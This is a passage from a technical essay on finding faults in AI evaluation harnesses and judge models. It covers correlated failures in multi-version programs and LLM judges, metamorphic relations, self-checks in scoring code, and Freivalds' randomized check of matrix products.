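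If two programs with yes-or-no outputs both fail on the same input, they must give the same wrong answer, because only one is possible. Most harnesses have this kind of output, since they reduce each reply to "correct" or "incorrect". In the earlier example about pencils, one extraction rule returned 7 instead of 84 and another returned nothing. Two harnesses with these rules would both mark the correct reply wrong, so comparing their marks would show agreement. Comparing the extracted answers would reveal the problem.

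In an appendix to *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (Knight, 1987), a progress report to NASA, Brilliant and Knight model how much identical failures slow down a comparison. Suppose version A has a fault that causes a failure on a proportion p of inputs. On a share r of those failures, which they call the overlap ratio, version B gives the same wrong output. With a perfect oracle, testers would need 1/p inputs on average to find the fault. A comparison reveals it only on the remaining failures, so at worst it takes

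1 / ((1 − r)p)

inputs. It can be quicker, because the testers may first notice B's fault on an input where A is right. Once they have corrected B, it no longer matches A's wrong outputs, and all of A's failures become visible. If B's fault shows up alone as often as A's does, the average is

(2 − r) / ((2 − 2r)p)

Compared with a perfect oracle, the testers need this many times as many inputs:

| Overlap ratio | Average case | Worst case |
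|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 5.5 | 10 |
| 0.98 | 25.5 | 50 |
| 1 | never found | never found |

The 1986 experiment first led Brilliant and Knight to think that comparing programs' outputs would be a dangerous way to test critical software. They became more hopeful when they examined the individual faults, because pairs with identical behaviour were very rare. More often, two faults gave the same wrong output on some inputs and failed separately on others, so more testing would eventually expose them.

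Compiler testers can generate as many test programs as they need, but a benchmark has a fixed set of questions. On 1,000 questions, a fault that affects 1% of answers causes about ten failures. If the overlap ratio is 0.9, a comparison reveals about one of them on average, and there is a 37% chance that it reveals none.

The model also assumes that testers investigate every disagreement and fix the faulty program without adding new faults. As they do, the remaining faults are increasingly shared ones. After a very long comparison, two programs may never disagree again but still give identical wrong answers.

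Comparisons have nevertheless found many faults. Brilliant and Knight cite a German reactor project in which an automatic comparison found 18 errors, about 14% of the total, after all other testing had finished. Bishop reports that when researchers reran PODS with comparison testing, they found 31 of 33 distinct faults. The comparison also exposed a fault shared by the original project's final versions. Everyone had thought those versions perfect, but the original acceptance test was wrong.

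Bishop warns against letting a majority vote decide which program to investigate. In the PODS rerun, researchers analysed all three programs whenever they found a difference. If they had analysed only the outvoted program, they could have missed a fault shared by the other two.

### The dispute over the experiment

Knight and Leveson's results drew strong criticism from Algirdas Avižienis, an early proponent of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles, and from his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. Knight and Leveson published their reply, which quotes the critics at length, nearly five years after first presenting the experiment.

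The critics mainly objected to how the students had worked. Avižienis called it a "casual programming process" and argued that a rigorous one would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. Joseph considered 200 acceptance tests far too few for critical software. Knight and Leveson answered that the students had tested their own programs first, and that the 200 tests only checked that each program was fit for the experiment. They considered the average program's failure rate, 0.07% of inputs, comparable to that of industrial software. They also pointed out that nobody had shown that a stricter process reduces joint failures. It may not, because a tester may overlook the same special case as the programmer.

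Avižienis and Lyu also said that their own experiment, in which six teams each wrote a flight control program in a different language, had given different results. Of the 82 faults removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson replied that independence concerns failures rather than faults, and that different faults can cause failures on the same input. The UCLA group had published no failure rates for that experiment, so nobody could tell whether its programs failed independently.

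Critics also complained that the problem was too small to allow much diversity, with a six-page specification compared with UCLA's 64 pages. Knight and Leveson said their specification was short because it left the choice of algorithm to the programmer, while UCLA's prescribed algorithms and intermediate results. Both experiments were small by industrial standards.

Joseph also objected to the definition of failure. In his view, a three-version system produces a wrong result only if two versions make similar errors, so different wrong outputs shouldn't count as a failure. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that can't produce an answer has also failed. That is reasonable for an aircraft, which needs an answer immediately. Joseph's distinction is more useful to someone testing a harness, who is looking for disagreements. But when the votes were recounted separately for each of the 241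 values, the results did not change.

The best reply to the critics came from a separate experiment at NASA. A group led by Eckhardt, which included Kelly, one of the critics, collected the same kind of data from twenty programs written with a method closer to UCLA's. It also rejected the hypothesis that the programs fail independently. According to Bishop, the NASA task allowed little error masking, so masking can't fully explain joint failures.

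The critics had a stronger case when they questioned how far the numbers apply elsewhere. Knight and Leveson had themselves limited their conclusion to the one problem they studied. The factor of 36 came from small geometric programs with yes-or-no outputs, so it is a poor estimate for two evaluation harnesses, although there is good reason to expect some dependence between their failures too.

### What imperfect diversity is worth

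Additional versions can still be useful when programs don't fail independently. Les Hatton, who analysed the same data, argued in 1997 that several imperfectly diverse versions can be a better investment than one carefully written version. Knight and Leveson's tables support the first part of this argument, that several such versions can improve reliability. The average program failed on 702 inputs per million, while the average group of three, using a majority vote, failed on about 37. This was about a 19-fold improvement, although the group would have failed on only about one input per million if the programs had failed independently.

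It is harder to tell whether the money would have been better spent on one version. Knight and Leveson noted in their reply that almost none of the university experiments had compared N-version programming with alternatives such as more thorough testing or formal proof. More than a decade later, in *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) found clear evidence that diversity improves reliability somewhat, but no agreement on how much.

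Van der Meulen had far more data, from the Online Judge, a programming contest website that had collected over 2.5 million programs for about 1,500 problems. He analysed more than 60 of the problems, using only each author's first submission to keep the programs separate. Among reliable programs, two failed together about a hundredth as often as a single program failed. Comparing two such programs would thus miss roughly 1% of failures, close to the 1.8% implied by Knight and Leveson's tables. Unreliable programs failed almost independently, as Eckhardt and Lee's model would predict if the failures were spread over many inputs.

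These programs were short, and contest problems have a precise specification and one right output for each input. Harness developers often have only a prose description of the benchmark, and other experiments suggest that this makes shared faults more likely. In the German reactor project, the specification caused 12 of the 104 faults found, but 10 of the 18 that survived acceptance testing. In PODS, where the programmers were experienced and quality control was good, every fault found by comparing the finished programs came from an omission or ambiguity in the requirements. Five of these faults appeared in only one version, because the teams had interpreted the text differently, and two others appeared in two versions. Comparison would have missed a fault if every team had misinterpreted the text in the same way, because the programs would have agreed.

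## Shared failures in AI-written programs and AI judges

Cost used to be the main objection to writing a program twice, but a coding agent can now write a second version of a harness for little more than the agent's running cost. However, a language model often wrote the first version too, and another model may be judging the replies. If language models tend to make the same mistakes, comparing their work will miss more faults than the experiments with human programmers suggest.

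### The 1986 experiment with coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave Knight and Leveson's anti-missile specification to five agent systems, including Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex. The systems ran 23 models between them, and each model tried to write the program in Python, Rust and Pascal, for a total of 69 attempts. Twelve attempts produced no usable program, five programs crashed immediately, and four gave a wrong output in the 200 acceptance tests. The other 48 ran on a million random inputs, with a Python reference program as the oracle.

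More than half of the 48 programs never failed. If the others had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 115 inputs, but this happened on 429. A separate analysis, Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?*, examined each language separately and found the same pattern. The Pascal programs, for example, had 426 joint failures, compared with the 6 expected if failures were independent.

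Most of the joint failures came from one geometry mistake, concentrated in two of the conditions that ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. To check this, a program should find the smallest circle that contains all three points. Many programs instead found the circumcircle, which passes through all three and can be much larger. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) are almost in line. A circle of radius 5 contains them, but their circumcircle has a radius of 13. If the given radius is 6, a program with this fault wrongly reports that the points don't fit.

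The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs by models from different companies. In 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, both programs failed at least once. In 81 of those pairs, they failed on exactly the same inputs. The published totals are consistent with 18 of the 48 programs failing on the same 419 inputs. If so, a tester who compared one of those 18 with another program chosen at random would have had a 36% chance of picking one with the same fault and missing all 419 failures. Among the students' programs, a random comparison missed at most about 2% of failures.

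Ron and colleagues blame weaknesses in the specification for most of the errors. That explanation fits a smaller group of failures, where the specification didn't say which of two angles to compare with a threshold, and the choice mattered only when three points were almost in line. It doesn't fit the failures involving the circle, because the specification clearly stated what the circle had to contain. The programs used the wrong geometry, as several of the students had.

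Majority voting reduced the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. This threefold improvement is much smaller than the 19-fold one for the students' programs, and much of it came from outvoting one program that failed on 10,469 inputs, which added 218 to the average for single programs. If 18 programs had the shared fault, that fault added about 157 to the same average. A group of three has the fault whenever two of its members do, so the fault added about 131 to the average for groups, which is nearly all of it. Voting therefore removed almost every unshared failure but only about a sixth of the shared ones.

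### Changing the model, the language or the prompt

Results from one specification can't show how common such overlaps are. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming contest problems. The models wrote programs in five languages and with three kinds of prompt: a plain instruction, a request to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution. The researchers discarded the 41% of programs that failed any of three basic tests and ran the rest on about 30 tests per problem.

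To measure joint failures, they compared programs two at a time. If program i fails Fᵢ of T tests and program j fails Fⱼ, independent failures would overlap on

E = Fᵢ × Fⱼ / T

tests on average. The co-failure statistic, Z, is the observed overlap minus E, divided by the standard deviation that chance would produce. Suppose each program fails three of ten tests. The expected overlap is 0.9 and the standard deviation is 0.7, so if both fail the same three tests, Z is (3 − 0.9) / 0.7, or 3. That is the highest value possible with ten tests. The average was 2.04 on the ordinary tests, of which each problem had ten. It was 3.39 on edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows. Part of that increase comes from the number of edge-case tests, about 21 per problem, because Z can go higher when there are more tests.

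A second measure, redundancy effectiveness, shows how much of the possible benefit a majority vote achieves. It divides the actual gain in reliability by the gain that independent failures would have produced. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.91 for a vote among five, and the effectiveness was 0.44, which implies that independent programs would have reached about 0.95. The benefit depended mainly on whether the programs came from the same model:

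| Programs in the vote | Three programs | Five programs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Same kind of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Different models, languages or prompts | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Asking one model for an unconventional solution is therefore a poor substitute for asking another model. But even mixing models didn't beat using the best model alone. OpenAI's GPT-OSS had a reliability of 0.98 by itself, and the most reliable pairing, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, reached 0.97.

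Shared misconceptions are less of a problem for a tester who compares programs than for a system that has to take a vote. Nogueira and colleagues read roughly 650 faulty programs and found that one misconception often caused many different patterns of failure. On one grid-layout problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different ways, mostly because they relied on overall properties, such as the grid's dimensions, and ignored the layout. Two such programs can defeat a vote on some tests, but on others only one of them fails, and comparing the two reveals the fault.

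Most of the twelve models were small or old by 2026, such as Claude 3 Haiku and Qwen2.5-Coder. Ron and colleagues used stronger ones, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but these weren't the strongest models of late 2026 either. Better models will write fewer faulty programs, but it is unclear whether their remaining faults will overlap more or less. In the contest problems, the stronger models' faults overlapped less with those of the others, partly because the stronger models avoided simple errors that the weaker ones shared, such as using methods too slow for large inputs. Studies of question answering and judging have found the opposite trend.

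### When the second author sees the first version

Human teams in the earlier experiments worked apart, but an agent that writes a program often writes its tests in the same session. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured how this affects the tests, using five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. They collected faulty programs that the models had written for three sets of Python tasks, leaving out those with obvious faults. The models then wrote tests for each task. Tests written before any code caught about 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests written after the faulty code. Asking the model to reason step by step made no difference.

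A model that reads faulty code tends to write tests that expect the faulty behaviour. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) points out that these tests pass, so a team that judges tests by whether they pass will count them as good. The same could happen if an agent reads the existing harness before writing a second one. Even the tests that models wrote without seeing the code missed three quarters of the faults.

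### Judges that make the same mistakes

Judge models, the language models that score other models' answers, can share errors without seeing each other's work. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer. They used 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Stanford's HELM leaderboard, and 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard. When two models on HELM were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the Hugging Face questions, which usually had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

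Some agreement above chance is expected, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others, to people as well as models. But this doesn't explain why some pairs of models agreed more than others. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. On HELM, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them. Coming from a different company is therefore weak evidence that a second model will make different mistakes.

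Kim and colleagues then used one model as the judge, marking the others against its answers. If the judge's answer is B but the correct answer is C, it marks models that chose B as right and models that chose C as wrong. Judges therefore tended to overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially related ones, and to underrate more accurate models. A laboratory that uses an older model to mark a newer one may underestimate the newer model's accuracy.

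Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges favour models that resemble them. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so the researchers designed a measure of similarity, CAPA, that allows for this:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. If they were independent, both would be right on 64% of questions and would choose the same wrong option on about 1.3%, so they would agree on about 65% by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, CAPA is about 0.42. The full version of CAPA uses the probability each model gives to every option, not only its first choice.

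Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark 39 models' written answers to difficult exam questions without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, even after adjustment for the models' accuracy (the remaining correlations were 0.35 to 0.65). For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version with a key, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%, so the judge had ranked the two in the wrong order.

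Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. These results are correlations in multiple-choice data, and they don't show why the mistakes converge.

### How many votes a panel is worth

Some teams use a panel of judges and take the majority verdict. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much the extra judges contribute, using a formula from survey statistics. If k judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, they are worth

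k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent votes. Kohli's nine judges, from seven model families, decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation was 0.391, so the panel was worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. At that correlation, no number of judges would be worth more than 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of questions and its best member on 71.8%.

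Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so some of the errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. But the panel was still worth only 2.7 independent votes on the questions where at least 80% of the people agreed. Difficulty also explains little of the overlap, because the correlation between the judges' errors fell to 0.06 when Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among questions that people found about equally hard. Rewording the prompt or raising the temperature hardly changed the result, and asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

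Evidence is mixed on how much it helps to use judges from different model families. In Kohli's panel, the correlation was 0.44 between judges from the same family and 0.39 between judges from different families, and the three most similar pairs each combined judges from different families. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports a larger gap for judges checking online shopping labels, with correlations of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. Those 21 judge configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, and adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt.

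Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested the newer judges GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two replies. Each was right on 91% to 93% of the pairs, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. If two such judges were each wrong on 80 of 1,000 pairs, they would both be wrong on about 49, compared with about 6 for independent judges. Because each pair has only two replies, they would choose the same wrong reply on those 49, so comparing their choices would reveal only about 31 of the first judge's 80 errors.

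The three judges did worse on safety data. On 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of human judgements about harmful and harmless replies, their average accuracy was 71% and their errors had a correlation of 0.60. The majority verdict was right on 68% of pairs, so voting was slightly less accurate than the average judge.

A panel of judges can have a high number of effective votes and still be unreliable. In one experiment, Hossain and colleagues changed the reference labels so that a group of judges who shared a bias based on the order of the replies was wrong more often. The majority's verdicts became less accurate, but the judges' votes became less correlated overall, so the formula's estimate of effective votes rose from 3.4 to 6.0. Testers therefore need to check which judges fail together as well as the average correlation.

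Shared errors also affect significance tests. If ten judges each mark 100 pairs of replies, a tester has 1,000 votes but only 100 pairs. When Hossain and colleagues treated every vote as independent evidence, they found a significant difference between two sets of replies in 79% of their samples from one category of questions. When they treated each pair as a single observation, they found a significant difference in only 52% of the samples.

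### Disagreement as a sign of error

A disagreement between two models is harder to dismiss than an agreement. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes a migration task in which a wrong translation had passed its checks. The researchers found the error only when they tried a second model to save money and it disagreed with the first on that item.

For programs, Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, turned this idea into a measurement. They had a model write several programs for the same task and ran them all on the same inputs. Let E be the chance that one of the model's programs gives a wrong output on a random input, and let I, the incoherence, be the chance that two of them give different outputs. If each input has only one right output, two different outputs can't both be right. The chance that at least one of two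 programs is wrong is at most E + E, so

I ≤ 2E

If two programs disagree on 6% of inputs, their average error rate must be at least 3%. We can calculate this minimum without knowing any of the correct answers.

Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models on MBPP and HumanEval, two collections of short Python tasks. Each model wrote ten programs per task, which were run on 1,000 inputs. Among the tasks where the programs made errors, disagreement between programs revealed a problem in 69% of MBPP tasks and 66% of HumanEval tasks. Ranking the models by how often their programs disagreed gave almost the same order as ranking them by correctness (correlations of 0.92 and 0.94).

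Generating more programs helped, but with diminishing returns. With GPT-4o, two programs per task revealed 40% of the faulty MBPP tasks, ten revealed 72% and fifty revealed 81%. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1 raised detection from 54% to 81%, because the programs became more varied. Zero incoherence was only weak evidence of correctness. On MBPP, the average error rate was 30% over all tasks and 19% on tasks where the programs never disagreed. If every input has exactly one right output, a disagreement always means that at least one program is wrong, but benchmarks don't always guarantee a single right output.

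Disagreement between models is also useful for checking answers. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026), a second model reads the first model's answer once, without generating any text. On three sets of questions, the signal from the second model predicted errors better than the first model's own uncertainty did. Using a second model stronger than the first helped on open trivia questions but made no difference on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

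### What kind of diversity to pay for

The easiest precaution is to give the second author only the specification, not the first harness or its tests. After that, using a different model helps more than changing the prompt or programming language. A different company's model is a reasonable first choice, but to find out whether two judges make different mistakes, a team has to run both on trusted examples and count how often both are wrong. Hossain and colleagues suggest about 100 such examples. That is enough to detect heavy overlap between judges that are often wrong, but two judges that are right 92% of the time would make only about eight errors each, so a team with accurate judges needs more examples.

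A weaker judge is a mixed blessing. In Hossain and colleagues' data, the errors of small open models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the leading models, but the small models were wrong about a third of the time. Take the same 1,000 pairs, on which a strong judge makes 80 errors. A rough calculation from the published averages gives:

| Second judge | Disagreements to read | Errors of the first judge revealed |
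|---|---|---|
| Another strong model | 62 | 31 |
| A small open model | about 350 | about 44 |

With the small model, a reviewer finds about 13 more errors but has to read nearly 290 more pairs. The extra reading may be worthwhile for a few hundred replies in a test of dangerous abilities, but probably not for a routine benchmark.

Adding a second scoring method may be more useful than adding a second judge. For example, a program that checks the contents of a retrieved file is unlikely to misjudge the same attempts as a judge that reads the transcript. None of these studies measured how much such a pairing helps. Knowing where programmers tend to make mistakes is also useful. A single test with three points nearly in a line could have exposed the circumcircle fault in every program that had it.

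Human review is the most expensive source of diversity, and teams usually reserve it for cases where the models disagree, but people should also check some cases where the models agree. Kohli estimates that panels of people are about twice as independent as panels of models, and when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. At that rate, a random sample of 50 unanimous verdicts would contain four or five errors on average, and the chance of it containing none would be less than 1%.

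## Checks that need no expected answer

Comparing two programs, or two judges, doesn't reveal the mistakes they share. Testers can also check a program against itself. They may not know the right output for any single input, but they often know how the outputs for two related inputs should compare, or what must be true of an intermediate value in the calculation.

### Metamorphic relations

Suppose a program calculates sines and nobody has a table to check it against. The tester can't tell whether its answer for x = 1.234 is right, but knows that sin(π − x) = sin x for every x. So the tester runs the program again on π − 1.234, or about 1.908, and should get the same answer apart from rounding. A program that treats its input as degrees instead of radians returns 0.0215 for the first input and 0.0333 for the second, so it must be faulty.

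This rule is a metamorphic relation. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed using such rules to learn more from tests that a program has already passed, since testers usually learn little from them. They assumed that the program still had a fault and used the passed test to design the next one.

One of their examples is a program that solves systems of equations but has a fault in how it chooses which equation to work on next. For one system of three equations, it returns the correct solution, (0, 0, 1/3), so a tester who substituted these values into the equations would find nothing wrong. But the order of the equations can't affect the solution, and if the tester swaps the second and third, the program reports that there is no solution.

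A relation can raise false alarms if it doesn't hold for a correct program. In a network of two-way roads, the shortest route from A to B is as long as the shortest route from B to A. As Chen and colleagues note, this relation doesn't apply to a network with one-way streets.

### A score that ignored false positives

Intersection over union, the measure of how well a predicted region of an image matches the true one, shows how a relation can expose a fault in scoring code. Let TP (true positives) be the number of object pixels that the model marked, FN (false negatives) the number it missed, and FP (false positives) the number it marked outside the object. Then

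IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

Zhao and colleagues report that Hugging Face's function for this, mean_iou, instead computed recall, the share of the object that the model found:

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

With 6 true positives, 2 false negatives and 2 false positives, IoU is 0.60 and recall is 0.75. Both are believable scores. If the tester then edits the prediction to mark four more pixels outside the object, IoU must fall to 6/14, or 0.43, but recall stays at 0.75. If the score doesn't change, the tester has found the fault without needing to know that the right answer was 0.60.

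A different relation could miss this fault. Swapping the predicted region with the true one leaves IoU unchanged, because the swap only exchanges FP and FN. In the original image both are 2, so recall doesn't change either and the faulty function passes. After the tester adds the four pixels, the same swap changes recall from 0.75 to 0.50 and exposes the fault.

The real function was more complicated than Zhao and colleagues' description suggests. A 2024 copy of its code, Hugging Face's *Mean IoU*, computes the union as the predicted area plus the true area minus the overlap, so it does count false positives. In its documentation's example, one class has 3 true positives, 1 false negative and 4 false positives. The function returns 0.375 for that class, which is the correct IoU, whereas recall would be 0.75.

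However, the function first discards every pixel whose true label the user has chosen to ignore, often the background. If all of a class's false positives fall on those pixels, none are counted and the score equals recall. This is probably the behaviour that Zhao and colleagues describe. A tester who put the four extra pixels on another labelled object would see the score fall and conclude that the function worked. The score would stay the same only if the extra pixels were all on the ignored background.

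Whether this is a fault depends on what the background label means. In some datasets it marks areas that nobody labelled, and ignoring them is sensible because predictions there can't be checked. If it means that no object is present, a model could mark the whole background as "car" without lowering its score.

### Relations for a harness

Testers can apply most relations for scoring code to saved replies, without running the model again. Each row of this table describes a change to the saved data and a fault that the change could expose:

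| Change | What must follow | Possible fault |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the questions, keeping each with its own reply and key | Every mark stays the same | The harness matches replies to the wrong questions |
| Score each half of the questions separately | The marks add up to the original total | The harness drops an incomplete final batch |
| Reorder the list of wordings that mean "unknown" | Every mark stays the same | The code expects fixed positions, as it did for BBQ |
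| Write 1200 as 1,200 in a reply | The mark stays the same | The scorer can't read commas |
| Add a sentence on why the other options are wrong | The mark stays the same | The scorer takes the last option mentioned |
| Replace a reply with the reference answer | The score doesn't fall | The scorer rejects the reference's format |

Zhao and colleagues suggest the last relation and recommend running such tests whenever the code changes. They consider these tests especially useful for harnesses that measure a single specialized ability.

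One check replaces a model's reply with the reference answer and confirms that the score does not fall. This check can miss a scorer that can't parse the reference answer. Such a scorer may give zero to every reply to that question, including the reference itself, so the replacement changes nothing and the scorer passes. Requiring the reference answer to get full marks would expose the fault, but that is a test with a known answer.

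Violations are harder to interpret if a relation involves running the model again. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) applied relations to language models on several tasks. In a manual review of 967 violations, 62% were judged to be real faults. Some of the false alarms came from questions with several right answers. For example, a model asked how David Bowie is related to "Space Oddity" might correctly answer "singer" the first time and "author" the second. Tests with labelled answers found more faults overall, but the relations found some that those tests missed.

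### Judges that change their minds when the order changes

When a judge model chooses the better of two answers, their order shouldn't affect its choice. Testers can check this by swapping the answers and running the judge again.

Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, did this with twelve judges and 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. For each pair, the judges compared the answers on five criteria, including truthfulness and safety, and could declare a tie. On average, 35.2% of verdicts changed after the swap. The table shows five of the judges. Its last two columns give the share of comparisons in which the judge chose whichever answer came first, or whichever came second, both times:

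| Judge | Verdict changed | First both times | Second both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.6% | 2.2% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.2% | 2.2% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5 | 16.8% | 1.0% | 6.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 31.9% | 4.9% | 5.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.9% | 45.7% | 3.5% |

The remaining changes were between a tie and a preference. Testers need to look at individual pairs because an average can hide the effect of order. Qwen3-32B had almost no overall preference for either position, yet nearly a third of its verdicts changed with the order. All five judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be more consistent.

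Judges also change their verdicts more often when the answers are similar in quality. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* that even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of difficult cases, in which a single model had written all the answers. This matters for a safety team comparing two versions of one model, because the two versions will often give similar answers.

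Feng and colleagues also tested transitivity. A judge that prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. They had judges compare six answers to each question, which makes 15 pairs, or 30 verdicts when each pair appears in both orders. They counted the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for all 30 to fit one ranking, with ties allowed. Human judges also did badly on complex questions, where they were inconsistent on 33% of pairs and an average of 6.5 of their verdicts would have had to change.

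A judge can change its verdict after a swap without making a mistake. If two answers are equally good and the judge can't declare a tie, either choice is acceptable. A judge whose replies are partly random may also change its verdict when nothing has been swapped. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) ruled out both explanations for four small open models by using JudgeBench, where each pair has a reference verdict, and removing the randomness from the judges' replies. No verdict changed when they repeated 100 pairs in the same order, but swapping the answers in those pairs changed between 19 and 47 verdicts, depending on the judge.

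Each of the four judges changed its verdict on between 31.5% and 50.4% of the full set of 534 pairs. If one answer in each pair is better, a judge's minimum error rate is half its disagreement rate, as with programs. A judge that changed its verdict on 31.5% of pairs would therefore be wrong in at least 15.75% of its verdicts.

The real error rate was much higher, because consistent verdicts were often wrong too. When the verdict stayed the same after the swap, the judges agreed with the reference only 60% to 69% of the time. The swap test is more useful for comparing judges than for estimating their error rates. Across the thirteen models that Feng and colleagues tested, the more consistent judges were usually more accurate on RewardBench 2, a benchmark with reference verdicts (rank correlation 0.89).

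Checking whether a judge's explanation supports its verdict is less useful, because a judge can explain a wrong verdict coherently. Mikhailov and colleagues gave people only the judges' explanations and asked which answer each explanation favoured. When the judge's verdict was wrong, readers inferred the same verdict from 87% of the explanations and the right one from 2%.

### Self checks inside the harness

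A self check, or assertion, is code inside a program that tests whether a value is acceptable. It needs only one run, whereas a metamorphic test needs at least two, and it can examine intermediate values that never appear in the final report. The programmer writes a condition, puts it where the value becomes available and decides what the program should do if the condition fails.

Suppose a harness loads 1,000 questions. It marks 940 replies and sets aside 35 that reached the length limit and 20 that it couldn't read. That makes 995, so five questions are missing. Without a check that the groups add up to 1,000, the harness might calculate a believable score from the rest. It should also check that each question's identifier appears exactly once, because losing one question and counting another twice would leave the total correct.

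A harness can also check for answers cut off at the length limit. The software that runs a model usually records whether each reply ended naturally or reached the limit, so the harness can make sure that it never silently marks an unfinished reply as wrong. In the joint trial on school arithmetic, the government institutes did not find out that their length limits differed until they compared logs. Each institute could have used this check to count the replies that its own limit had cut off.

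If a harness uses the model's probabilities for four answer options, rescaled over just those four, it can check that none is negative and that they add up to 1, apart from rounding. This would catch code that passed on raw logits by mistake. It could miss a fault described by Zhao and colleagues, in which a scorer needs a probability for each option but receives only the model's final choice. If the software represents a choice of B as 0, 1, 0, 0, the numbers add up to 1, and the scorer treats the model as completely certain. The harness could catch this by giving a warning when every probability in a run is exactly 0 or 1.

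Harnesses often lack such checks. In Zhao and colleagues' study, missing or inadequate checks caused more than a fifth of the issues at the scoring stage. Of all the issues they caused, more than 10% occurred at each of the five stages of evaluation, from installation to reporting, which was true of no other cause.

A self check can rest on the same mistaken assumption as the code around it, especially if one person wrote both. A programmer who believes that the last number in a reply is always the answer might check only that every reply contains a number, and the reply about pencils would pass that check.

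### A check with a proven error bound

Self-checks usually test only part of what makes an output correct. For example, a self-check can quickly confirm that a sorted list is in order, but the program might still have lost or changed an item. For some calculations, random tests can check the whole result and put a limit on the chance of missing an error.

Rūsiņš Freivalds, a Latvian computer scientist, devised a test for matrix multiplication in the 1970s that needs no expected answer. It is relevant to language models because they spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. To check a matrix C that a program has computed as the product of A and B, the tester makes a column r of random zeros and ones and calculates A(Br) and Cr. If C is correct, the two results must be equal.

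Take this product:

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], AB = [19 22; 43 50]

where semicolons separate the rows. Suppose a faulty program returns 51 instead of 50. With r = (1, 1), Br is (11, 15) and A(Br) is (41, 93), but Cr is (41, 94), which reveals the error. With r = (1, 0), both calculations give (19, 43), because the zero removes the column that contains the error. Of the four possible choices of r, two reveal it and two miss it.

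For a wrong product of any size, each random r misses the error with probability at most 1/2. Let D = AB − C, and suppose the entry d in row i and column j of D isn't zero. The test misses the error only if every entry of Dr is zero, including entry i. With the other entries of r fixed, changing entry j from 0 to 1 changes entry i of Dr by d, so at most one of the two choices can make it zero.

If a product is wrong, twenty independent random choices of r all miss the error with probability at most (1/2)²⁰, which is less than one in a million. Multiplying the probabilities is valid because the tester chooses each r independently. It was not valid for N-version programming because the programmers' mistakes were not independent.

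The test also takes little computation. Multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns by the ordinary method takes about 69 billion multiplications, while twenty rounds of the test take about 1 billion.

The one-in-a-million guarantee assumes exact arithmetic. Rounding usually makes A(Br) and Cr differ slightly even if C is as accurate as the number format allows, so the tester has to set a tolerance, and a small enough error can then pass all twenty rounds. If the check is done at high enough precision to add almost no rounding error, the guarantee still holds for any C with an entry that is off by more than twice the tolerance. Changing the entry of r that multiplies the wrong entry shifts the difference between A(Br) and Cr in that row by more than twice the tolerance, so the differences before and after the change can't both be within the tolerance.

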